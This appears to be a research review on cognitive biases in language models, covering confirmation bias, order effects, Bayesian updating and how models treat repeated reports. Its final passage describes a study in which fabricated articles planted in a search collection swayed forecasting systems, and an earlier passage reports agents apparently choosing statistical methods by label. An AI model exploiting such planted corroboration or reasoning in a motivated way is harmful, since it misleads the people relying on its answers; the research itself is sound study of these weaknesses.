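| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 73% | 0.66 |

Every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its own guess. Models that more often proposed triples that contradicted their guesses also tended to find the rule more often. But turning on written reasoning made all three Qwen models more successful, even though they then proposed fewer such triples. Their gains must have come from something else, perhaps from thinking of better rules or learning more from each answer.

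The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the player picks a property of the last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. Under the second, the player looks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six reasoning models, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and 57% with the second. Among the five non-reasoning models, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second. Reduced confirmation bias may not explain the improvements. The first instruction raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59%, but its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests barely changed.

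Fine-tuning Qwen models on the tests that a model had proposed under the "opposites" instruction also worked, even once the instruction was removed. When the small 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the 32-billion model's tests, its success almost tripled. Models trained on their own outputs also improved at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the small model was told whenever its answer was wrong and could retry up to five times. It solved 60% of them after the training, compared with 33% before. The larger model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The retries required trying something different but not weighing evidence, since the model was told when it was wrong.

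Bertolazzi and colleagues' June 2026 game uses words instead of numbers and is designed so that the first guess is usually too narrow. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to work out that the rule is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so "vertebrates" or something narrower is a natural first guess, and only a test such as three insects can show that the rule is broader. Twelve models played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of them, GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without reasoning, in 41%. Small reasoning models did badly, with 21% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for GPT-5-Nano.

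Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without reasoning. Models that used a larger share of positive tests tended to be less successful (a correlation of −0.78 across the twelve models). Each model also answered the questions about its own games in a separate conversation. It sometimes answered incorrectly, but these errors made little difference to which models won.

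In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, the reasoning models generally made fewer positive tests. But the study compared different models, so the reasoning models' age and general ability may explain their better choices. In Jhaveri's games, by contrast, switching on reasoning made Qwen choose more positive tests.

The strongest models often failed for another reason. They started guessing that the rule was about spelling, such as "all the words start with the letter a". This happened at least once in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games and 98% of those of another strong model, GLM-5. (A failed game runs for all 20 turns, which leaves more time for a silly guess, so some of this is a consequence of failing.)

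Some apparent confirmation bias may be a tendency to stay close to whatever is in the context. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reasoning models chose which chemical or biological candidates to test next. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, yet kept choosing candidates similar to ones already in the prompt. Removing the history of past results restored exploration. In Wason's game, 8, 10, 12 is also a small variation on 2, 4, 6, and an instruction to look for opposites would help whether the cause is confirmation bias or staying close to the context.

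### Can a rational agent predict its own change of mind?

The other kind of confirmation bias, giving agreeable evidence extra weight, is harder to detect outside artificial problems. One approach uses a consequence of Bayes' rule. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should already be more confident today. In symbols, if E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up:

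P(claim) = P(E) × P(claim | E) + P(not E) × P(claim | not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability, and it must equal the prior. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 80%, and a test comes out positive 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The chance of a positive result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. A positive result raises the probability of the claim to 92.3%, and a negative one lowers it to 36.4%. The weighted average is 0.78 × 92.3% + 0.22 × 36.4% = 80%, the same as the prior.

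Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Rational agents can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, so the common summary that they can't is slightly wrong. In the example, a rise is much more likely than a fall, but the rise would be 12 points and the fall 44, so the expected change is zero.

The *Martingale Score*, from December 2025, checks whether this holds across many questions. It is the slope M in a fitted line:

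change in belief = M × prior + constant

A rational agent's score, M, should be zero. If M is 0.10, beliefs in two claims that start at 20% and 80% will on average end up 66 percentage points apart instead of 60. The researchers call this divergence belief entrenchment.

They applied it to models that reasoned step by step about three kinds of question: forecasts from prediction sites, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. These are the scores per step without any special instructions:

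| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

The pattern was weakest for forecasts. Across all the prompts tested, 51 of 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Telling models to be critical of their prior opinion barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 to 0.072. Having a model debate a copy of itself removed the pattern for forecasts but raised the scores for paper decisions in four of the six models. In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, so the entrenchment seems to have made forecasts somewhat less accurate.

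It's less clear that confirmation bias caused the models to move further towards their first impression. They did so by writing about it, without receiving any new evidence, which is a different fault from rejecting an unwelcome fact.

The measurement also has two problems. First, the prompt asked the judge for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores partly reflect how convincing GPT-4o found the argument. Other judges, including two people, gave similar ratings, but they may all have been reacting to the same persuasive text. Second, a model can get a positive score because its first estimates were too cautious. If 80% of the claims it first rates 60% likely are true, more thought should raise its probabilities on average. The link with worse forecasts suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

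Random measurement error can't explain the positive scores, because it tends to make scores negative. If the judge rates the first step too high, its next rating will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have retreated from its prior. The overreaction to experimental results in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* remained after a correction for this error, with negative scores for all five models. Their beliefs moved most after the first batch of data and more reasonably after that. So models can drift towards their priors when they have only their own reasoning to go on, and abandon those priors too readily when they receive data.

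### When is doubt reasonable?

*Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) quotes a famous 1979 description of confirmation bias, which says that people "accept confirming evidence at face value while scrutinizing disconfirming evidence hypercritically". This may be sensible. For example, a physicist who reads about a perpetual motion machine should doubt the report before doubting the laws of physics. The paper shows that even a perfectly rational person can behave this way if checking evidence takes effort, because evidence that fits their beliefs may leave them too little reason to check further. If checking takes little enough effort, the rational person always checks and the pattern disappears.

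A small calculation shows a limit to this defence. Suppose half of all sources are right 90% of the time, the other half are right 50% of the time, and a reader can't tell them apart. If the reader is 99% sure of a claim and a source contradicts it, the probability that the source is one of the reliable ones falls from 50% to 18%. If the source had agreed, the probability would have risen to 64%. So the reader is right to trust a source less when it disagrees.

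A report has the same weight whether it agrees or disagrees with what the reader already believes. A source picked at random is right 70% of the time, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or 3.7 decibans, in favour of whatever it says. If the report contradicts a belief the reader holds with 99% probability, that probability should fall to 97.7%. A reader who trusts the source less because it disagreed, and so gives the report less than 3.7 decibans, counts the prior twice.

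In real cases, the experimenter doesn't know how reliable a model thinks a source is, and the model may have good reasons to doubt it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this problem by stating every rule and using invented words, so that a model's knowledge of the world is irrelevant. In a simplified example of this style, a model is told that kitylus normally glow and that Deraw is a kitylu. It should conclude that Deraw glows, then drop that conclusion if a later sentence says that Deraw is an exception. A program works out the correct answer after every sentence.

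The bias gap is the difference between a model's accuracy after a supporting fact and its accuracy after a fact that defeats the conclusion, measured when the model has just answered "yes". The test problems involved default rules, as above, and properties that categories pass down to their subcategories unless something blocks them.

| Model | Gap with default rules (points) | Gap with inherited properties (points) |
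|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −1 | 31 |

Sadhu and colleagues found statistically significant bias in 17 of 19 tests. After being given a fact that overrode a default rule, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. Reasoning almost eliminated the gap in Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, had one of the largest gaps with default rules.

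Some models correctly identified how a new fact affected a conclusion but still answered wrongly about the conclusion itself. In 95% of cases, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the defeating fact as weakening the conclusion, but it answered the question about the conclusion correctly in only 20%. When the researchers asked about the fact's effect first, the gap for Gemma-4-26B-A4B rose from −1 to 26 points, so its apparent lack of bias depended on the order of the questions.

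This design rules out reasonable doubt about the source, but not simpler faults. The main comparison includes only cases where the model had said "yes". In those cases, a model that tended to repeat its last answer, or just to say "yes", would be right after supporting facts and wrong after defeating ones. Adding cases where the model had said "no" and a new fact should change its answer to "yes" would separate a preference for "yes" from a preference for its own view. Separating a tendency to repeat answers from confirmation bias would be harder, and might need graded probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

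Another design keeps the data fixed and changes what they describe. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave artificial datasets to four agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which analysed them with code. One task was to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical in every run, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, "X" or COVID-19 vaccination. Yang had already asked the agents which of these causal claims they found more likely. Similar tasks concerned election fraud and the prospects of an invasion.

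In all three areas, the agents said "yes" most often when the label matched their prior belief and least often when it conflicted with it. Yang points out that this alone could be good Bayesian reasoning, since people with different priors should reach different conclusions from the same data. How the agents analysed the data is more revealing. In the medical data, adjusting for clinic visits that came after the exposure hides a real harmful effect. This adjustment is a mistake whatever the exposure is, so an agent that makes it for the vaccine but not for alcohol isn't just applying a prior.

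Yang found that the label changed how some agents worked, including how many analyses they ran and which statistical models they chose. The effect was clearest in the medical task and weaker in the other two. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. Giving the agents less choice of method reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them.

### Good and bad outcomes

A long line of research on people studies confirmation bias through repeated choices. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, brought this method to language models. Claude-1.2 chose between pairs of slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing, and the researchers fitted its choices with a simple learning rule:

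new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The rate could differ between outcomes that were better than expected and those that were worse. For Claude-1.2, it was 0.86 for better outcomes and 0.08 for worse ones. If the model expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise its estimate by 21.5 cents and a loss would lower it by 2 cents. People show the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

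When Claude-1.2 was also shown what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it learned more from that machine's bad outcomes than from its good ones. For both machines, then, it gave more weight to evidence that its choice had been right, which optimism alone would not explain. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that somebody else had chosen. Schubert and colleagues also trained artificial agents only to earn as much as possible in such games, and these agents developed the same biases. Biased beliefs can therefore help in winning these games, at least while the machines' odds stay the same.

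It should be less useful when the odds change. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models turned small early preferences into lasting ones. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, April 2026), from the same research group, had models choose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. One planet might win 80% of the time and the other 20%, but the odds could reverse or become even, and the prompt warned that the odds would change. The table's human figures come from an earlier experiment, and its model figures come from the version in which the next set of odds was random.

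| Player | Switched after a loss | Choices before leaving the old best planet | Expected coins lost after a change | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins. Wang and colleagues conclude that they make too little of losses. That is convincing for DeepSeek-V3.2. A player who chose at random would win 125 times on average, and DeepSeek won 118 times here and only 84 times when the odds followed a fixed cycle. (No set of odds lasted more than 16 choices, so the 27.4 must include choices made after the odds had changed again.)

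People are a doubtful standard for the other two. Someone who is 90% sure they have found the 80% planet, and thinks it is otherwise the 20% one, should still be 69% sure after a loss, so they should stay. Switching after half of all losses is probably too often. Gemini switched much less than people did, won about as many times and lost fewer coins after a change. The evidence that Gemini learned unequally from wins and losses also depends on the fitted formula. In the simpler formula, its learning rates for wins and losses were 0.25 and 0.26. When the formula allowed for learning about the planet not chosen, they were 0.37 and 0.14 on the fixed cycle.

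Optimism and confirmation bias predict the same thing when evidence that a model chose correctly is also good news, so telling them apart requires cases where bad news would confirm what the model already believes. Optimism also seems to depend on how a model is trained. *OptimismBench* (2026), which measures whether models overrate good outcomes, compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. This training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased it in all four pairs of Llama models.

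The medical cases in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* can help test for confirmation bias because the models' initial estimates ranged from low to high risk. A model with this bias should respond more to good news about patients it considers safe and more to bad news about patients it considers in danger. When the evidence was strong, bad news had a larger effect than good news at every level of risk, even as a share of how far the estimate could move in that direction. The difference was by far the largest for the patients at lowest risk, where bad news contradicted the model's estimate most. Models also tend to give too much weight to advice that disagrees with them, so a general preference for agreeable evidence can't fully explain how they revise their beliefs.

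## Does the order of the evidence change a model's conclusion?

Two of the biases already discussed predict opposite order effects. A model that favours evidence for its existing belief should form a view from the first items and then discount later items that contradict it, which produces primacy. A model that discounts its prior at every update should rely mostly on what it read last, which produces recency.

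### When should order matter?

Under Bayes' rule, the weights of independent pieces of evidence add, so their order makes no difference. When two reports overlap, whichever comes second adds less than it would have alone, but the total is still the same in either order.

Order can matter when the order itself carries information. A temperature of 39°C followed by one of 37°C suggests that a patient is recovering, while the reverse suggests a new fever. A note reading "ignore the previous result" refers to a different result if it is moved to follow a different one. If lawyers usually open with their best evidence, a weak opening is a reason to expect that later evidence will be no stronger.

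Models can learn when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments to predict a participant's next answer from earlier ones. In one task, people picked the odd one out of three objects in a series of unrelated trials, and shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the predictions. Shuffling did change them, as it should, in a task where people chose between payments at different times and each offer depended on the previous answer.

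### Primacy and recency in people

The psychologist Solomon Asch published the classic primacy experiment in 1946. He described a person to one group as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and gave another group the same words in reverse order. The group that heard the favourable words first formed the better impression. Asch thought the early words changed how people understood the later ones. For example, stubbornness may seem like firmness in someone we already consider intelligent.

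Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, from 1992, explains how recency can arise. In the model, each item moves a belief in proportion to the room left in that direction:

after support: new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)

after refutation: new belief = old belief − strength × old belief

Suppose a belief starts at 0.5, and a supporting item and a refuting item each have a strength of 0.5. Support raises the belief to 0.75, and refutation then halves it to 0.375. In the opposite order, refutation lowers the belief to 0.25 and support then raises it to 0.625, so in both orders the final belief has moved from 0.5 in the direction of the last item.

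Support that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 has a likelihood ratio of 3, so under Bayes' rule, equally strong refutation would divide the odds by 3 and return the belief to 0.5. The model instead divides the odds by 5, from 3 to 0.6. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the general prediction that the same contrary evidence has more impact when the current belief is stronger.

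*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. Two supporting items with strengths a and b leave (1 − a)(1 − b) of the original room for belief to rise, whichever comes first. Grether's formula with d below 1 does predict an order effect. With a d of 0.88 and an even prior, items worth 10 and then 2 decibans bring someone to 10.8 decibans, while the reverse order brings them to 11.8. Unequal items on the same side can therefore distinguish between the two explanations of recency.

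*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested people and found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the items were further apart, and training didn't remove it. But the equations above describe people who state a belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy when people answer only once, after a short and simple series, as Asch's participants did.

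### Candidates, trials, curves and patients

In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's experiment for three commercial models, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six adjectives, but one list began with the three favourable words and the other with the three unfavourable ones. The models first chose which candidate to interview. In a second test, they rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5.

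| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the candidate with favourable words first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose the candidate with unfavourable words first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| No choice | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Rated the candidate with favourable words first higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rated the candidate with unfavourable words first higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
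| Same rating | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

The form of the question reversed the effect for GPT-4o, which showed primacy when choosing and recency when rating. Claude refused to choose because the candidates had the same characteristics, yet it rated 22.5% of the pairs unequally when it saw the candidates separately. The rating task is closer to Asch's design, in which each group heard only one order, and all three models leaned towards recency in that task. Random variation can't explain this lean, since it would favour both orders equally. Hämäläinen reports how often the ratings differed but not by how much.

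An experiment from June 2026 suggests primacy instead. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tested six models on evidence from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models received the evidence in three equal instalments and decided after each one whether to convict. In the "prosecution" order, the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, and in the "defence" order it came last. The models convicted more often in the prosecution order, even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule.

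After the first instalment, GPT-5 with those instructions convicted in 87.0% of cases in the prosecution order and 21.9% in the defence order. A perfect Bayesian's verdicts would also differ at that point, because the model had seen the most damning third of the evidence in one order and the least damning third in the other. The fair comparison comes after the last instalment, when the model has seen all the evidence in both orders, but the paper shows that gap only in a graph.

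Conviction rates also fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which is odd for models that give too much weight to early evidence. The fall is correct if the later evidence favoured the defendant. If it weakly supported guilt, the models made a different mistake by treating it as a reason to doubt guilt.

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) used numerical evidence, which is easier to hold constant. They showed a language model 20 points on an unknown curve, one at a time. After each point, they asked the model for the curve's height at 41 places, without written reasoning, and measured its confidence from token probabilities. They presented the same points with the most informative first, the least informative first or in random order, and ran each order 60 times. For comparison, they gave the points to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that estimates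 a curve and the uncertainty around it.

The Gaussian process reached the same final state in every order, but the language model did not. Lei and Cooper show the size of this difference only in graphs. The language model's confidence also fell before it recovered, and it fell earlier when the informative points came first.

That dip may be reasonable, since someone who expects a straight line and then sees a bend should become less confident. The Gaussian process couldn't respond this way because its settings were fixed, so its uncertainty depended only on the points' horizontal positions, not their heights. This doesn't justify reaching different conclusions from the same 20 points, though.

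Lei and Cooper also inserted a false point either midway or near the end, and the model recovered less from the late one. This could be a recency effect, but Lei and Cooper chose each false point to contradict what the earlier points suggested, so the evidence also differed between the two versions.

The same problem is worse in a simulated medical case from *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, November 2025). GPT-4o played the doctors of a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Real specialists have disagreed for decades about whether infections can cause such illnesses. The child saw a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist in six different orders, with visits to a paediatrician before, between and after them. Each order had 16 visits and was run three times. After every visit, the doctor's belief that an infection had triggered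 the illness was scored from 0 to 10.

Scores ranged from 3 to 8. The paediatrician's belief rose significantly after the first specialist only if that specialist was the rheumatologist. The rheumatologist's belief was higher when the child had seen the neurologist before the psychiatrist than when the psychiatrist came first.

However, a test result appeared only if a doctor requested the test, so a different order of specialists could produce different evidence. Later doctors also read earlier doctors' notes, so their opinions were partly responses to those notes. When the paediatrician had seen only one or two specialists, the order also determined whose opinions were available, as in the first round of the courtroom experiment. With 18 runs, the study shows that the order of visits can matter in such a system, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would draw different conclusions from the same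 file. To test that, researchers could fix the test results and notes in advance and shuffle them.

### Are models Bayesian on average?

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. Many had argued that this was approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea using exchangeability, the requirement that every ordering of the same observations be equally probable. For two coin tosses, this means:

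P(heads, then tails) = P(tails, then heads)

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 50% on the first toss. On the second toss, it gives heads 60% after a head and 50% after a tail. It therefore gives "heads, tails" a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "tails, heads" 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its predictions aren't exchangeable. They also break the martingale property from the previous section, because before any toss they imply a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55% chance of heads on the second toss, compared with 50% on the first.

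Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property, which must hold for any exchangeable sequence, meaning one whose probability doesn't depend on its order. They showed models 50 coin tosses, had them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted. Most models behaved as a Bayesian would over 25 generated tosses, though GPT-4 was the main exception, and failures were more common over 100. Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short texts about patients' symptoms.

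If a drug company halfway through a trial asks a model to fill in the remaining patients' results, for example, the conclusion could depend on which patient the model fills in first. But Falck and colleagues didn't shuffle the evidence in the prompt, so their results don't show how much shuffling it would change an answer. The models they tested are also old.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) shuffled the evidence in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that the order of the evidence affects models' predictions, which violates exchangeability, and ask how much this reduces accuracy. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B predicted the next symbol after a sequence of 256 zeros and ones. With a single ordering, its predictions were about 0.02 bits worse than a Bayesian's. Averaging its predictions over many orderings reduced the gap to about 0.002 bits.

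So the model was nearly Bayesian on average, at least in this simple task. But a model that predicts the next symbol well may still respond poorly to later evidence. Li and colleagues' models could give almost the same estimate whether they were shown a list of tosses or a summary of it, but then respond very differently to new tosses.

Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, which gives a model each token's position in the text. When they trained small networks without it, reordering the symbols made no difference. When they restarted the position count at each example in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of 21. But the same change made the model's predictions much worse in a task where the first example had a special role. A model without position information would also struggle when order matters, as with a corrected test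 result or a patient's history.

### Does primacy or recency win?

The experiments don't support a single answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* found primacy with biological evidence in four of the models it tested. The coin flips in Gupta and colleagues' experiment produced recency, with old flips fading quickly in small Llama models. (LLM judges can also favour an answer because of its position, but that is a preference between competing answers.)

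A model's ability seems to predict how strong the effect is better than anything predicts its direction. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then name the biased one. The researchers fitted a memory parameter β to each player's choices. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds ago has this weight relative to the latest evidence:

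weight = e^(−βk)

With a β of 0.1, the first of 15 presses has about a quarter of the weight of the last. A negative β gives early evidence more weight, and a β of 0 weights all rounds equally. The best players had values near 0, while weak models often had strongly positive or strongly negative ones. Extended reasoning usually moved a model towards 0. In one game, the evidence began to favour a different button around round 11. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b switched to that button when reasoning at length, but stayed with its early favourite when reasoning briefly.

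The parameter is hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random, so some of the extreme values may mean little. Guiomar and colleagues also didn't present the same evidence in different orders, since players chose their own buttons.

Hogarth and Einhorn's distinction between answering after every item and answering once doesn't fully predict order effects in language models. The courtroom models gave a verdict after every instalment, which should have favoured recency, but they showed primacy. Giving an early verdict may have made them more likely to repeat it. Asking some models for a verdict only at the end would test this. For now, anyone using a model to weigh evidence needs to measure its order effects on the task and wording they plan to use.

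### Does averaging over orders help?

One remedy is to show a model the same evidence in several orders and average its answers. In the belief-adjustment example, 0.375 and 0.625 average to 0.5, the correct value.

Chlon and colleagues prove more generally that averaging a model's probabilities across orders gives a log loss no higher than the expected loss from picking an order at random. Log loss is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 90% in one order and 50% in another. The penalties are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The averaged probability, 70%, has a penalty of 0.36. Averaging can still do worse than the best order, which here has a penalty of 0.11.

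The gain from averaging over orders depends on the task. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples in the prompt left Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 70%. Averaging gave the wrong answer to 359 questions, and the model had answered 319 of those wrongly in every order. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each, averaging raised the typical probability of each correct token by about 11% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

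Averaging also can't correct for evidence that a model underweights in every order. With ten equal items and a d of 0.88, averaging the log-odds from one order and its reverse gives each item between 56% and 66% of its proper weight. The items count almost equally, but together they still get only about 60% of the weight they should.

Testing two orders may be enough for a first check, since ten items can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways and testing them all is impractical. If the answers differ widely, the model's conclusion depends heavily on the order, and a user who saw only one order could not have known this.

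Other remedies change the model. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that mainly makes answers more consistent across orders. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses a design in which the model reads all the observations without any order, so their order can't affect each prediction. This doesn't guarantee exchangeability, because the predictions in the coin example weren't exchangeable even though a single earlier toss has no order.

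Shuffling items is safe only when their order carries no information. A series of temperatures has to stay in sequence, and a correction has to stay with the result it corrects. An agent that chose each experiment based on the previous one can still have a fresh copy of the model read the results in several orders, if each result comes with a full description of its experiment.

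## Do models treat repetition and disagreement as evidence?

Averaging over several orders doesn't help with repeated evidence. A model still has to treat three copies of a news report as one report, whatever order they come in.

### Three copies of one report

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a newspaper report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The report justifies a probability of 80%, and so do three copies of it. A reader with correlation neglect treats the copies as independent, multiplies 4 × 4 × 4, and gets odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, counting 18 decibans of evidence instead of 6.

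The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann published an experiment on this mistake in 2019. Participants estimated an unknown number from the noisy signals of four computers. In one version, they saw the first computer's signal directly. For the other three, they saw only reports from intermediaries, each of which averaged its own computer's signal with the first computer's.

Suppose the first signal is 100 and the other three are 0. The participant sees 100, 50, 50 and 50, where each 50 is the average of the first signal and one of the others. Averaging the four numbers gives 62.5 because the first signal is counted in all of them. Doubling each 50 and subtracting 100 recovers the three zeros, and the average of the real signals is 25. Many participants treated the reports as independent, although most had the arithmetic skills to recover the signals. Directing their attention to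 the underlying signals helped considerably, so a large part of the difficulty was noticing the overlap and thinking it through.

### Reprints, paraphrases and planted articles

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared the wording of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave four models false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted.

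| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
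| Three identical reports and a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The mistake is the jump in acceptance between the first two rows, which was very large for the two small models. The smaller rises for the Gemini models could be chance, and Flash had almost no room to rise. Accepting a false claim wasn't a mistake in itself, because nothing in the prompts set the false claims apart from true ones, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, so their acceptance didn't simply increase with the number of copies. Some of phi4's longer answers also ran past the length limit and counted as not accepting the claim.

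Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Three reprints of one story should count as much as the story alone. Gemini accepted the story alone 64% of the time but never accepted the reprints with the note, perhaps because it treated the note as a warning about the story. The inconsistency was smaller when the model could also answer "unsure", with Gemini accepting 11% of claims based on one report and none with the note.

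Paraphrasing removes the easiest clue that two texts share a source. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web documents for each. On a sample of 200 questions, models received up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

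| Model | Changed its answer, different documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases | Documents needed, different | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Adding paraphrases of one document changed answers slightly more often than adding different documents did. When a model changed its answer, however, it took fewer different documents than paraphrases on average, as the last two columns show. Different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as more were added.

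These results are not enough to conclude that the models prefer repetition to independent support. About three quarters of the documents in the collection were rated "weak", so a set of different documents often mixes a good argument with poor ones, while ten paraphrases of a good argument are all good. Different web pages may also draw on the same source. But even if the two kinds of set were only equally persuasive, the models would be giving the later paraphrases too much weight.

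Repetition had less effect when the models started with one document on each side. In that case, Llama-3.1-70B responded more to new documents than to paraphrases, though the smaller models didn't always do so. Asking a model what influenced its decision is unreliable. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, its answer was right for 26% of questions.

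Someone can also create repetition on purpose. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added fabricated articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones and let three forecasting systems search it. The systems used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. In one system, among forecasts that started on the other side of the 50% line, a single fabricated article per question pushed 56% across. Three articles pushed 70% across, five pushed 74% and ten pushed 89%. For comparison, merely rerunning the system moved 12% of forecasts across the line, and five balanced articles moved 30% of the low forecasts above it.

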